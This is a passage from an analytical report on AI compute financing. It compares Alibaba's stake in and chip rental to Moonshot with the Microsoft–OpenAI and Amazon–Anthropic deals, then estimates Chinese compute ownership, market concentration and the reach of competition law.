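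Losing exclusivity has not hurt Microsoft's sales. In the year to June 2026, it recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI, including the revenue share, and OpenAI still owed it $6.0 billion at the end of that year (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). In the next three months it recorded another $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11% of its total revenue. That was more than it made in the quarter from either Xbox or search and advertising (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*).

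### Anthropic's investors and suppliers

Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic by June 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) divides this into $8 billion of convertible notes, bought between 2023 and 2025, and $10 billion of non-voting preferred stock, bought in the second quarter of 2026. The stock purchase was part of Amazon's April commitment to invest up to $25 billion more, of which $15 billion remained.

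Google invested about $23 billion in Anthropic before it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November, and bought about $10 billion of shares at the listing price. Microsoft and Nvidia have also committed up to $5 billion and $10 billion respectively (Fortune, 2026). The listing price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites the final prospectus for the stakes of the two largest cloud shareholders, 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google.

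Anthropic's listing documents also give its spending commitments. It filed the first version on 26 October and an amendment on 2 November. The table uses figures from the amendment and annual averages from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

| Cloud company | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5bn |
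| Amazon | $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0bn |
| Microsoft | $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7bn |

If Anthropic uses less than the Google or Amazon minimum, it must pay the difference. It can end any of the three contracts if the supplier commits a serious breach and does not fix it, and it can cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. The three contracts make up 31% of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure.

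Anthropic also trains and runs its models on several kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and conventional graphics chips. Its 2026 Series H funding announcement listed up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon, five gigawatts of TPUs from Google and the chip designer Broadcom, and access to the Colossus data centres of SpaceX, which owns a direct competitor, SpaceXAI. Supporting several kinds of chip is expensive, but it lets Anthropic keep working if one supplier fails to deliver. Anthropic still calls Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner.

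### The terms side by side

The entries in the Alibaba column come from Alibaba's annual report, accounts from unnamed people and the estimates above, while those in the American columns come mostly from filings and company statements.

| | Alibaba–Moonshot | Microsoft–OpenAI | Amazon–Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share owned | 36% in March 2024; estimated at 21–25% in July 2026 | About 27% in October 2025, probably less since | 14.6% in November 2026 |
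| Money invested | $0.8bn by March 2024; later sums not disclosed | More than $13bn | $18bn by June 2026, up to $15bn more to come |
| Cash or credits | Just under half in credits, according to unnamed people | Mainly cash, according to one unnamed person | Money for notes and preferred stock |
| Spending commitment | Not disclosed, apart from the credits | $250bn on top of earlier commitments | At least $110bn over ten years |
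| Exclusive supplier | Not disclosed; Moonshot has reportedly used others | No; ended in stages in 2025 and 2026 | No |
| Votes and board seats | Not disclosed | No right to appoint directors under the 2023 terms | No votes |
| Rights to the technology | Not disclosed; anyone can download the models | Non-exclusive licence to 2032 | Sells Claude on its cloud; no wider licence announced |
| Chips | About 20,000 Nvidia Hoppers, according to unnamed people | Mainly Nvidia | Mainly Amazon's own Trainium |
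| Investor's own models | Qwen | MAI | Nova |
| Published contract | None | None in full; company statements and a redacted UK decision | Several, with prices blacked out |

The stakes are the most similar part of the table. Alibaba and Microsoft each first held about a third of their developer, and new investors have since reduced both stakes. Amazon's stake is smaller, but would rise to 23.6% of Anthropic if it converted all its notes into shares, which is about the middle of the range estimated for Alibaba. Amazon can convert only while its stake is no more than 12%, and it chose not to waive this limit for the listing. It may well have wanted to stay below the size at which regulators or accountants treat an investor differently, though it has not said so.

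The size of an investor's stake is a poor measure of its control. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, but their class of stock has no votes except where the law requires them, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company organised by Anthropic's founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the directors. If Amazon sells its shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally convert into ordinary voting shares, so the buyer can vote on matters that Amazon could not.

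Alibaba may have more formal power over Moonshot than Microsoft has over OpenAI or Amazon has over Anthropic, depending on the rights attached to Alibaba's preferred stock. Those rights are undisclosed, and they are the most important information missing from the table.

### Who pays for the compute

In 2023, Anthropic's reported spending commitments to Amazon and Google roughly matched what the two companies were investing in it. By November 2026, Amazon had invested $18 billion and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, so the investment covers about 16% of the commitment. Microsoft's $13 billion investment covers about 5% of OpenAI's $250 billion order. Anthropic and OpenAI must get the rest from customers and other investors.

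Anthropic can probably pay for its contracts. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, and it spent 58% of that on compute and infrastructure. OpenAI's ability to pay is harder to judge because its accounts are private.

Moonshot's only publicly described spending commitment is the credits, and Alibaba's investment covered all of them. The FTC staff's phrase "circular spending" therefore fits Moonshot in 2024 better than it fits either American developer now. The phrase would fit Moonshot less well today if the company has used up its credits and pays cash for compute. That is quite possible, but no source has described how Moonshot pays.

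American suppliers have found other alternatives to cash as payment for compute. In March 2026, Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of rent on chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the agreement forbids paying out any of the $42 billion in cash. Interest of 9% a year is added to the debt every quarter. Some of the cloud providers' investments are also conditional. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue, and Amazon's later payments depend on how much capacity Anthropic takes. The exact targets are redacted.

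Like Alibaba's credits, the Broadcom notes let a developer obtain compute without spending cash up front, but Anthropic took on debt while Moonshot gave up shares. If the credits were worth $390 million, they paid for nearly half of Alibaba's stake. At the low estimate of 21% for that stake, the shares bought with credits were worth about $3.6 billion in July 2026. A $390 million debt growing at Broadcom's rate of 9% a year since February 2024 would have reached about $480 million by then.

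In hindsight, Moonshot therefore paid a very high price for its compute. But a year-old start-up with little revenue could hardly have borrowed $390 million at 9%, and if Kimi had failed, Alibaba could have claimed only what was left in the company under standard terms. Anthropic could borrow on Broadcom's terms in 2026 because it already had billions of dollars of revenue.

### 20,000 chips against gigawatts

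American companies usually describe their largest clusters by the electricity they use, because power has become harder to find than buildings. A server with eight H200s draws about 10 kilowatts, so 20,000 chips need 25 megawatts. Switches, storage and cooling bring the total to roughly 30 megawatts. The table compares this estimate with the American figures. Chips differ in how much computing they do per watt, so the multiples are only a rough guide.

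| Capacity | Power | Multiple of 20,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's reported chips, if they are H200s | About 30 megawatts (estimate) | 1 |
| Amazon's Trainium2 and Trainium3 chips for Anthropic, expected by the end of 2026 | Nearly 1 gigawatt | About 33 |
| All of OpenAI's compute in 2025 | About 1.9 gigawatts | About 63 |
| Amazon's new agreement with Anthropic | Up to 5 gigawatts | Up to 167 |
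| Google and Broadcom's agreement with Anthropic | 5 gigawatts | 167 |

The Trainium forecast comes from The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave the company's figure in January 2026. The five-gigawatt agreements cover capacity that the suppliers will mostly build over several years, so they aren't comparable to chips that Moonshot may already be using.

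In October 2025 Amazon announced that Project Rainier, a group of data centres it built for Anthropic, was running with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips. A Trainium2 does about two-thirds as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as an H200, so Rainier had about 17 times the rated speed of 20,000 H200s, or over 110 times that of 20,000 H20s. K3's main training run, estimated at 31 days, would take less than two days on Rainier at the same utilisation, though that utilisation would be hard to achieve on so many chips.

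The gap in spending is even wider. At $2 per chip-hour, Moonshot would pay Alibaba $350 million a year, or about $88 million every three months. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in three months, more than 110 times as much.

This gap matters a lot for competition between Chinese and American developers. A cluster of 20,000 fast Hoppers was enough to train K3, but American developers can use their extra compute to test more ideas, run more reinforcement learning and serve far more people. The gap is much less useful for understanding Moonshot's relationship with Alibaba, because Moonshot's reliance on Alibaba depends on how large the cluster is compared with Moonshot's own needs and income.

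The contract looks large relative to Moonshot's revenue. A year's rent of $350 million would be 117% of Moonshot's annualized June revenue, while Anthropic's entire compute bill was 58% of its revenue. The rent estimate relies on an assumed price and chip type, and Moonshot's revenue has probably grown since K3. But even at half the rent, this one supplier would have taken about the same share of Moonshot's annualized June revenue as Anthropic spends on all its compute suppliers.

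The contract looks small from Alibaba's side. OpenAI provides 11% of Microsoft's revenue, and Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon makes up about 19% of the unfilled orders at Amazon's cloud business. Alibaba's annual revenue is well over $100 billion, so $350 million from Moonshot would be less than 0.4% of it. Microsoft would have to explain losing OpenAI as a customer to its shareholders. Alibaba's shareholders might not notice the loss of Moonshot's rent, although they would notice a fall in the value of Alibaba's stake in Moonshot.

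### Scarcity that money can't fix

Anthropic has been short of compute too. In the third quarter of 2026, it spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which according to its filing cost significantly more than comparable compute under multi-year ones. Anthropic named this as one of two main reasons it went from an operating profit to a loss (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The other was a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' charitable donations.

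Anthropic got its chips by paying a high price, but Moonshot has also had to deal with legal restrictions. A higher bid would not have saved its Indonesian deal, because the data centre needed a US licence. Moonshot could in theory bid for Nvidia Hopper chips already in China, but Nvidia has stopped shipping more there.

This difference matters most because it changes what a cloud company can do to its customer. If Amazon declined to renew part of a contract with Anthropic in 2026, Anthropic could move the work to Google, Microsoft or SpaceX, paying extra for a few months. Software written for Trainium would slow the move, but nobody would need a government's permission. If Alibaba did the same to Moonshot, Moonshot would have to find thousands of Hopper chips among the few Chinese companies that own so many, and most of the likely owners sell models that compete with Kimi.

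Legal limits on chip purchases also make Alibaba's own models a bigger problem for Moonshot than Amazon's are for Anthropic. Alibaba can't order more fast Hopper chips, so any it rents to Moonshot are unavailable for Qwen, whereas Amazon can order more Trainium chips and in time have enough for both Claude and Nova.

American developers worry about this as well, even though supplies are growing. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud providers may prioritize their own needs or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". Lichtenberg also quotes the company as calling the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Companies list almost every imaginable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that any cloud provider has done this, though it does show that Anthropic's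 lawyers thought the risk real enough to disclose.

American compute supply is also constrained. Power, memory chips and factory capacity limit how fast anyone can build, and a small American start-up could not outbid OpenAI for a large cluster. Lack of money limits such a company as much as licensing limits Moonshot. But Moonshot raised $3.5 billion in July and is no longer that small. An American developer with its valuation could very probably have rented 20,000 Hoppers, a generation that was already four years old, from any of several suppliers.

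A long contract would help Moonshot because a minimum spending commitment reserves capacity in a shortage, though it becomes a burden if demand falls. Amazon has to supply Anthropic until 2036, and Google has to do so until 2033. If Moonshot had a similar contract, Alibaba could not easily take the chips back for Qwen, and the rent would be a reasonable price for that protection. If the contract renews every few months, Moonshot has flexibility that it can barely use.

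### Open weights in place of a licence

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models was the most valuable thing it got from OpenAI apart from its shares. The licence let Microsoft build them into Windows, Office and Azure, and for years it kept Amazon and Google from selling them. Alibaba has no known licence of this kind from Moonshot and doesn't need one to run K3, since anyone can download the parameters.

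Moonshot is a less attractive partner for a cloud company than OpenAI was in 2019, because it can't sell exclusive rights to a model that it gives away. Alibaba therefore has to make its money from its shares in Moonshot, from renting it computing capacity, and from hosting Kimi. Alibaba also can't keep Kimi off other clouds, whereas Microsoft could keep OpenAI's API off them until April 2026.

Cloud providers have another kind of power over developers of closed models, because many large customers buy the models through cloud platforms. In 2023 Anthropic earned only 11% of its revenue through cloud marketplaces, but from January to September 2026 it earned 44% that way. The cloud providers can also see what Anthropic charges on their platforms and on what terms, according to the filing. Anthropic therefore depends on Amazon and Google for customers as well as chips, whereas Moonshot, as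 far as anyone knows, does not depend on Alibaba in this way.

Moonshot would like some of those customers, and has discussed sharing K3 revenue with all three American clouds. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that sharing revenue would turn the clouds from buyers into long-term partners (*US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3*, 2026). That is an optimistic reading of such early talks. A cloud has less reason to pay for parameters that are already public, unless the licence requires it or Moonshot offers support and early access to later versions in return.

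Open weights protect Kimi's users much better than they protect Moonshot. If Alibaba withdrew its chips, other hosts could keep serving K3, but Moonshot would have to rent those hosts' chips to train K4 on them. Open weights also protect only models that Moonshot has already published. An unreleased K4 would exist on whatever machines Moonshot was using to train it, just as an unreleased OpenAI model does.

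OpenAI needed terms with Microsoft that allowed it to release open-weight models. Since Alibaba invested, Moonshot has released the weights of its main models, including K3, which competes directly with Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba either has no veto over such releases or has chosen not to use one. It has released the weights of many Qwen models itself, so it may never have thought to ask for a veto.

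### How much is public

Anthropic published 33 exhibits with its first listing filing, including financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom. The exhibits show the interest rate on the Broadcom notes and the limit on Amazon's stake. Anthropic blacked out the prices per group of chips, the revenue targets tied to Google's funding and several of the prices at which notes convert into shares. American rules allow this for details that a company treats as confidential and that are not material to investors.

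Even these filings leave gaps. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission during the year. It found eighteen ties between Anthropic and other companies, of which both sides named only four. Akamai, a network company, reported a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic, but the prospectus does not name Akamai. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same convertible notes also differ by $15.7 billion.

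OpenAI is closer to Moonshot in this respect. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, as Moonshot did in Hong Kong in September. Neither filing is public. However, Microsoft reports how much OpenAI pays and owes it, and both companies announce changes to their main terms. Microsoft does not reveal its profit on the business. Alibaba has published one line about its shareholding and nothing about the compute rental.

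Alibaba's silence is not good evidence that the terms are unusual. Anthropic's contracts were just as secret until October 2026, and a customer that brings in less than 1% of revenue is too small for most companies to mention in their accounts. But because the terms are secret, Moonshot's other shareholders, who own roughly three-quarters of the company, may not know whether it pays Alibaba a fair price.

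### Whether Alibaba–Moonshot is China's Microsoft–OpenAI

Supporters of the comparison can point to how both relationships began. In each, a large cloud company bought about a third of a young developer that needed more compute than it could afford. The deal included compute from the start, and the cloud company hoped the developer's success would bring it other customers. Both cloud companies later ended up renting scarce chips to a competitor.

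They can also point to November 2023, when Microsoft helped reverse the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive without a board seat. Alibaba has most of what Microsoft used. If Moonshot's board removed Yang Zhilin, Alibaba could offer him and his staff jobs in a working AI laboratory, give them chips and start from K3's published parameters. It would lack Moonshot's unpublished research, whereas Microsoft's licence covered OpenAI's. But the staff would know much of it, even if trade-secret law limited what they could use.

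Microsoft made one very large investment, in OpenAI, and built its products around OpenAI's models, while Alibaba invested in at least five Chinese developers at about the same time and built its products around its own model, Qwen. Alibaba could therefore lose Moonshot and still have a strong model of its own, which Microsoft did not have in 2023. Microsoft also provided most of OpenAI's funding for years, whereas most of Moonshot's later funding probably came from investors other than Alibaba.

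The contracts also appear to differ. OpenAI promised Microsoft exclusivity and a licence. Nobody has reported that Moonshot promised Alibaba either one, and the reports about Blackwells suggest that it has been free to use other suppliers. An expectation that Moonshot will use Alibaba's cloud seems closer to Amazon's early deal with Anthropic, which left Anthropic free to use Google's too. Amazon and Alibaba also both design their own AI chips, although Anthropic trains on Amazon's and Moonshot is not known to train on Alibaba's.

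On paper, Alibaba's arrangement with Moonshot looks more like Amazon's with Anthropic than Microsoft's with OpenAI. In practice, Moonshot's position may be closer to OpenAI's before 2025, when OpenAI had a single source of compute. A contract had limited OpenAI to that source, and it got out by negotiating a new one, but Moonshot is constrained by American export rules that neither it nor Alibaba can change.

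How far this holds depends on which chips Alibaba rents to Moonshot. If they are H20s, Moonshot could replace them fairly easily, and Alibaba would have less power over it than Amazon has over Anthropic. If they are H200s or H800s, Moonshot would struggle to replace them at any price, and Alibaba has gained much of the hold that Microsoft gave up over OpenAI in 2025, without having to ask Moonshot for it.

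## What the arrangement means for who controls Chinese AI compute

When Alibaba rents chips to Moonshot, Moonshot uses them, but Alibaba largely controls them because it decides who gets them when the contract ends. Alibaba also owns them, unless they are abroad and belong to another company. Ownership, control and use can each be concentrated in a few organisations, and figures for one can be a poor guide to the others.

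The rental lets Moonshot run Kimi on chips that Alibaba could have used for Qwen, but it does not change who owns the chips. Alibaba keeps most of the control over them, although Beijing decides which companies may import Nvidia chips and US licences can limit who uses them.

### Who owns China's compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, compared with about 25% for Google alone. Epoch puts all Chinese owners in one category, so its figures do not show how much Alibaba has. They also leave out smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's, so Moonshot's 20,000 chips would count as Alibaba's.

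Researchers usually count compute in H100 equivalents, dividing each chip's 8-bit speed by an H100's. An H200 or H800 counts as one and an H20 as about 0.15. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria in ChinaTalk, uses this unit to add up all the compute Chinese companies could use, including chips they do not own.

| Where the compute comes from | Estimate in H100 equivalents | 90% range |
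|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Zakaria's total is about 14% of the world's AI compute, compared with Epoch's 5%, mostly because it includes smuggled and rented chips. Those are also the least certain estimates. Zakaria had to guess the number of undiscovered rentals, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggled chips at 660,000 H100 equivalents, nearly 50% more than Zakaria's estimate. The figure for legal purchases is the best supported, because the sellers are public companies that report their sales.

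In a companion ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino also arrived at 2.8 million H100 equivalents, by estimating how much work China's AI systems do. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because his result depends heavily on an assumption about how many chips are in use. Corvino calculated that the work needs at least 558,000 H100 equivalents, then assumed that only 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. Assuming 10% would have given 5.6 million, and 30% would have given 1.9 million.

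An official figure may be a better check. A Chinese government speech, linked in a reader's comment under Zakaria's article, put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If officials counted 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with Zakaria's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China, which excludes foreign rentals. If they counted 8-bit operations, it equals only half as many H100s.

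### Where 20,000 Hopper chips fit

The reported Alibaba cluster is a tiny part of China's total compute but possibly a large part of the country's training compute. The percentages below are calculated from the two ChinaTalk estimates.

| Compared with | Size | 20,000 H200s or H800s | 20,000 H20s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute available to Chinese companies | 2.8 million H100 equivalents | 0.7% | 0.1% |
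| Chips dedicated to training | 128,000 H100 equivalents | 16% | 2% |
| Legal sales of the same chip to China | 116,000 H800s; 1.5 million H20s | 17% of the H800s | 1.3% of the H20s |

The true share could be higher or lower than 16%. Corvino estimated that Chinese developers spend 298 million chip-hours a year on training, and assumed that each training cluster is active for only about four months of the year. If the clusters trained all year, about 43,000 chips would be enough, and 20,000 would be nearly half of them. But Corvino based the chip-hours on DeepSeek-V3, and K3's main run probably took about five times as many as V3's. The training pool in 2026 may therefore be much larger than 128,000 chips, which would make the share smaller.

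The H800 figure counts against one explanation of Alibaba's denial, that Alibaba was renting Moonshot H800s it owned. If Alibaba had bought a quarter of all the H800s sold to China, it would have about 29,000. Renting out 20,000 would leave less than a third of them for its Qwen team, which was already short of compute. It seems more likely that Alibaba would rent Moonshot a mix of H800s and H20s, which would also fit Bloomberg's description of the chips as Hoppers.

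Licensed H200s also look less likely. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* refers to H200 shipments "from August", after K3's launch and Bloomberg's story. If no H200s were delivered earlier, any that Moonshot was using in July were either outside China or in China without a licence. The H20 remains possible, although TechIntelPro reports that the research firm Omdia found Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance kept most of their H20s for their own projects.

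### Spending and cloud sales

Capital spending gives some idea of who will own the next chips. Rhodium expects Chinese AI infrastructure spending to double to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026. The rating agency Moody's expects leading Chinese technology companies to spend $140 billion to $165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, according to Caixin Global (2026). Alibaba spent 67.7 billion yuan in the June quarter and Tencent 52.8 billion, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти залучають понад $50 млрд на розвиток ШІ* (2026). ByteDance is private and does not publish comparable accounts, but Rhodium says its enlarged budget is the largest contributor to this year's growth.

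These sums include buildings, power equipment and ordinary servers, so they don't show how many chips a company bought. They can also leave out compute that it rents. Rhodium notes that Tencent's capital spending in the second quarter excluded about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments, which were nearly as large as the capital spending itself.

Cloud market shares are closer to a measure of control because they show who sells computing to others. Omdia's release on Business Wire put Alibaba's share of China's cloud infrastructure market at 37% in the last quarter of 2025. Compare the Cloud's *China's cloud market hits $14.7bn quarter as AI demand broadens* put Huawei's at 17% and Tencent's at about 10%. These figures are a year old. They also cover all rented infrastructure, including storage and websites, so a company could have a large share and few AI chips.

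Cloud market shares are an even worse guide to how many chips a company owns if it keeps most of them for its own use. ByteDance offers less than 10% of its compute for sale, according to Dataconomy (2025), so it could own more AI chips than Alibaba and still have a small share of the cloud market.

### A concentration index by owner and by user

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which squares each company's percentage share and adds up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal companies score 100. Omdia's three shares give:

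37² + 17² + 10² = 1,369 + 289 + 100 = 1,758

If the remaining 36% of the market consists of very small companies, it adds almost nothing to the concentration score of 1,758. If no company in it is larger than Tencent, it adds at most 336, for a total of 2,094. The American merger guidelines of 2023 call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, so China's cloud market is around that line, and Alibaba alone accounts for most of its score.

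No source gives the same shares by user, but an example shows how much counting by user could change the result. Suppose the three companies own AI chips in proportion to their cloud shares, use some themselves and rent the rest to many small customers. The table counts only the companies' own use, because a customer with less than 1% of the market adds less than one point.

| Shares counted by | Chips the three companies keep for themselves | Index |
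|---|---|---|
| Owner | Makes no difference | 1,758 |
| User | 80% | 1,125 |
| User | 50% | 440 |
| User | 20% | 70 |

If the companies rent out half their chips, the index falls by three-quarters, even though they still own all of them. Omdia's finding about H20s suggests that the companies keep more than half of their AI chips for their own use, which would put the real index towards the top of the table.

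Moonshot's rental alone has little effect on the index. If Alibaba would otherwise have used all its chips, moving 0.7% of China's compute to Moonshot would lower the index by about 50 points. If the rented chips are H20s, it would fall by only about seven points. The index does not change if compute is counted by owner.

Counting compute by user rather than owner can also make it look more concentrated. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that state-owned telecoms companies own a third of China's data-centre capacity, while ByteDance occupies about a fifth but rents nearly all of it. ByteDance would add almost nothing to a concentration index based on who owns the buildings, but 400 points to one based on who uses them. These figures do not show who owns the chips, because they measure electrical capacity for all kinds of computing, and tenants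 commonly own the servers inside a rented building.

### Pressure towards fewer owners

US export rules have favoured companies that could buy early and in bulk, and the November rule on overseas data centres is hurting developers that could not. Reuters reported that Zhipu had fallen behind schedule on its next main model. ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance to shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, reports Moonshot's warning that losing overseas compute could stretch its release cycle from six months to more than a year.

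The warning implies that about half of Moonshot's compute is overseas, if the speed of its work is proportional to its compute. That estimate is crude, and Moonshot had an interest in making the rule sound damaging, but overseas compute is evidently a large part of what it uses. If Alibaba's chips are in China, Moonshot will depend on them much more as it loses its overseas compute, but if they are abroad, Moonshot may lose them under the rule too.

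The rule also affects the large companies. Four people told Reuters that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers. Tencent may move as much as half. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company could lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres. Postponing part of that plan would still leave Alibaba in a much better position than a company that has to delay its only important product.

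Money is the second pressure. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek had once called chips a bigger problem than money, but *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying by November 2026, "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models". Yet *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October. That is more than the $10.2 billion Alibaba raised in its share sale. The best-known start-ups can still raise a lot of money, but Alibaba can also pay for chips with money from its shopping business, and it has customers who will rent the chips it does not need.

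The start-ups also share investors. WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026), a study of corporate records, covers DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun, MiniMax and Zhipu. Tencent has invested in all five and Alibaba in three. Not all of these investments come with a cloud contract, but a start-up choosing a cloud supplier has an obvious reason to consider one that owns part of it.

### Rival suppliers and Chinese chips

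Several other companies could supply compute in Alibaba's place. Huawei and Tencent sell cloud services, and ByteDance would have plenty of chips to offer if it decided to rent out more of them. *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reports that ByteDance increased its capital spending budget in May and set aside a larger share for Chinese chips.

The large companies may even have supplied each other. In 2025 the Chinese business outlet Caijing reported that Tencent and Alibaba had bought Nvidia chips from ByteDance's stockpile, worth about 100 billion yuan (Chen, *Tencent, Alibaba buy Nvidia GPUs from ByteDance stockpile, report says*). ByteDance denied it. If the report was right, rivalry does not stop these companies from trading chips, which would be good for Moonshot. But ByteDance and Tencent also sell their own AI models, so if Moonshot moved to either,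 it would still be buying compute from a competitor.

Rhodium attributes a fall in Tencent's capital spending in 2025 to trouble getting AI chips, and contrasts Tencent with Alibaba, which makes its own chips and has more access to overseas data centres.

Chinese chips could reduce everyone's dependence on old stocks of Nvidia hardware. Chinese suppliers shipped 1.65 million AI cards in 2025, or 41% of the market, against Nvidia's 55%, according to IDC figures in SemiWiki's *Beijing pushes domestic chips over foreign tech to cut dependence*. Huawei shipped about 812,000 of them. Measured by rated speed, Huawei had already overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of compute in China, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia can lead in cards shipped while Huawei leads in compute because Nvidia's H20s have low rated speeds.

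The supply of Chinese-designed chips is also concentrated. According to Zakaria's figures, Huawei chips account for about 78% of the Chinese-designed compute produced so far. The second-largest supplier is Alibaba's own T-Head, with about 70,500 H100 equivalents, roughly three and a half times the computing power of 20,000 fast Hoppers. A shift to Chinese chips would therefore reduce Nvidia's importance without necessarily reducing Alibaba's. Alibaba plans to spend more on T-Head in 2027.

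It is less clear whether Chinese chips can train a model like K3. Meituan has reportedly trained a large model on them, which suggests it is possible. But according to Tom's Hardware, Beijing had to withdraw demands that companies use domestic chips for training. Epoch AI studied more than 1,600 job advertisements from six Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot, and found that the companies still relied on Nvidia while exploring domestic alternatives. Production of Chinese chips is also limited. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, has suspended some orders from Chinese designers, and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has had trouble expanding.

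Companies can also avoid relying on a cloud company by building their own data centres, as DeepSeek and the social media company Xiaohongshu reportedly plan to do. Construction is relatively easy in China, where companies routinely complete a 100-megawatt site in under a year, according to Everlyn and colleagues. That is more than three times the power that 20,000 H200s would need. But DeepSeek would still have to buy chips in the same market as Alibaba.

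The supply of compute is therefore spreading faster for running models than for training them. In 2027, a developer will probably have several Chinese suppliers to choose from for the compute it uses to answer users.

### The power to ration a competitor

Critics of investor-cloud partnerships worry that a supplier will use its control of chips to harm a customer that competes with it. Microsoft's control of OpenAI's compute gave it that power, and Alibaba may have similar power over Moonshot.

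Cutting off Moonshot's compute would endanger Alibaba's stake in the company, and every other developer that rents from Alibaba would learn about it. Those developers are important to Alibaba's cloud business, and some could move to Huawei or Tencent.

Alibaba could also hold Moonshot back in less visible ways. It could fill Moonshot's orders for additional chips after Qwen's, offer it slower chips, or raise the price when the contract expires. Even Moonshot would find it hard to distinguish these from the normal effects of a shortage. Alibaba's cloud managers might themselves believe they were giving scarce chips to the team with the most urgent need, even if that team was usually Qwen.

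There is no evidence that Alibaba has done this, and the surge in demand for K3 is enough to explain July's subscription pause. Any supplier has to ration in a shortage, and one that had no shares in Moonshot might have rented the chips to whoever paid most. Alibaba at least profits when Moonshot does well. If Moonshot has a contract with penalties for late delivery, that would protect it from such delays.

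### What Chinese competition law can do

In 2021 China's competition regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for preventing merchants on its shopping sites from also selling through rivals. If Alibaba required the start-ups it invested in to rent only from its cloud, the regulator could treat that as a similar offence. But the reports describe only an expectation, and Moonshot has looked for chips elsewhere.

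The regulator would first have to show that Alibaba dominates a market. Chinese law presumes dominance when one company has half of a market, two together have two-thirds, or three together have three-quarters. Alibaba has 37% of the cloud market, Alibaba and Huawei have 54%, and those two plus Tencent have 64%, so no presumption applies. The regulator could still prove dominance with other evidence. It could also define a narrower market, such as renting out chips fast enough to train large models, where Alibaba's share might be far higher.

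Merger law also posed little obstacle to the 2024 investment. Companies normally have to notify the regulator of a deal only if the buyer gains control or decisive influence and at least two of the companies involved each have Chinese revenue above 800 million yuan. Moonshot was about a year old and had little revenue. The regulator can demand notification of smaller deals, but it needs a reason to do so.

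The regulator has paid more attention to Nvidia. It opened an investigation in December 2024, and in September 2025 announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law in connection with its purchase of the networking company Mellanox. That case concerned a foreign supplier during a trade dispute, so it is weak evidence of how the regulator would treat Alibaba.

China's AI rules deal mainly with the content that models generate and the data used to train them. The national rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 also encourage organisations to share computing resources, but they do not oblige a cloud company to rent chips to a competitor. Officials have helped concentrate ownership of AI chips by giving large internet companies priority when approving H200 purchases.

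### Fewer independent developers

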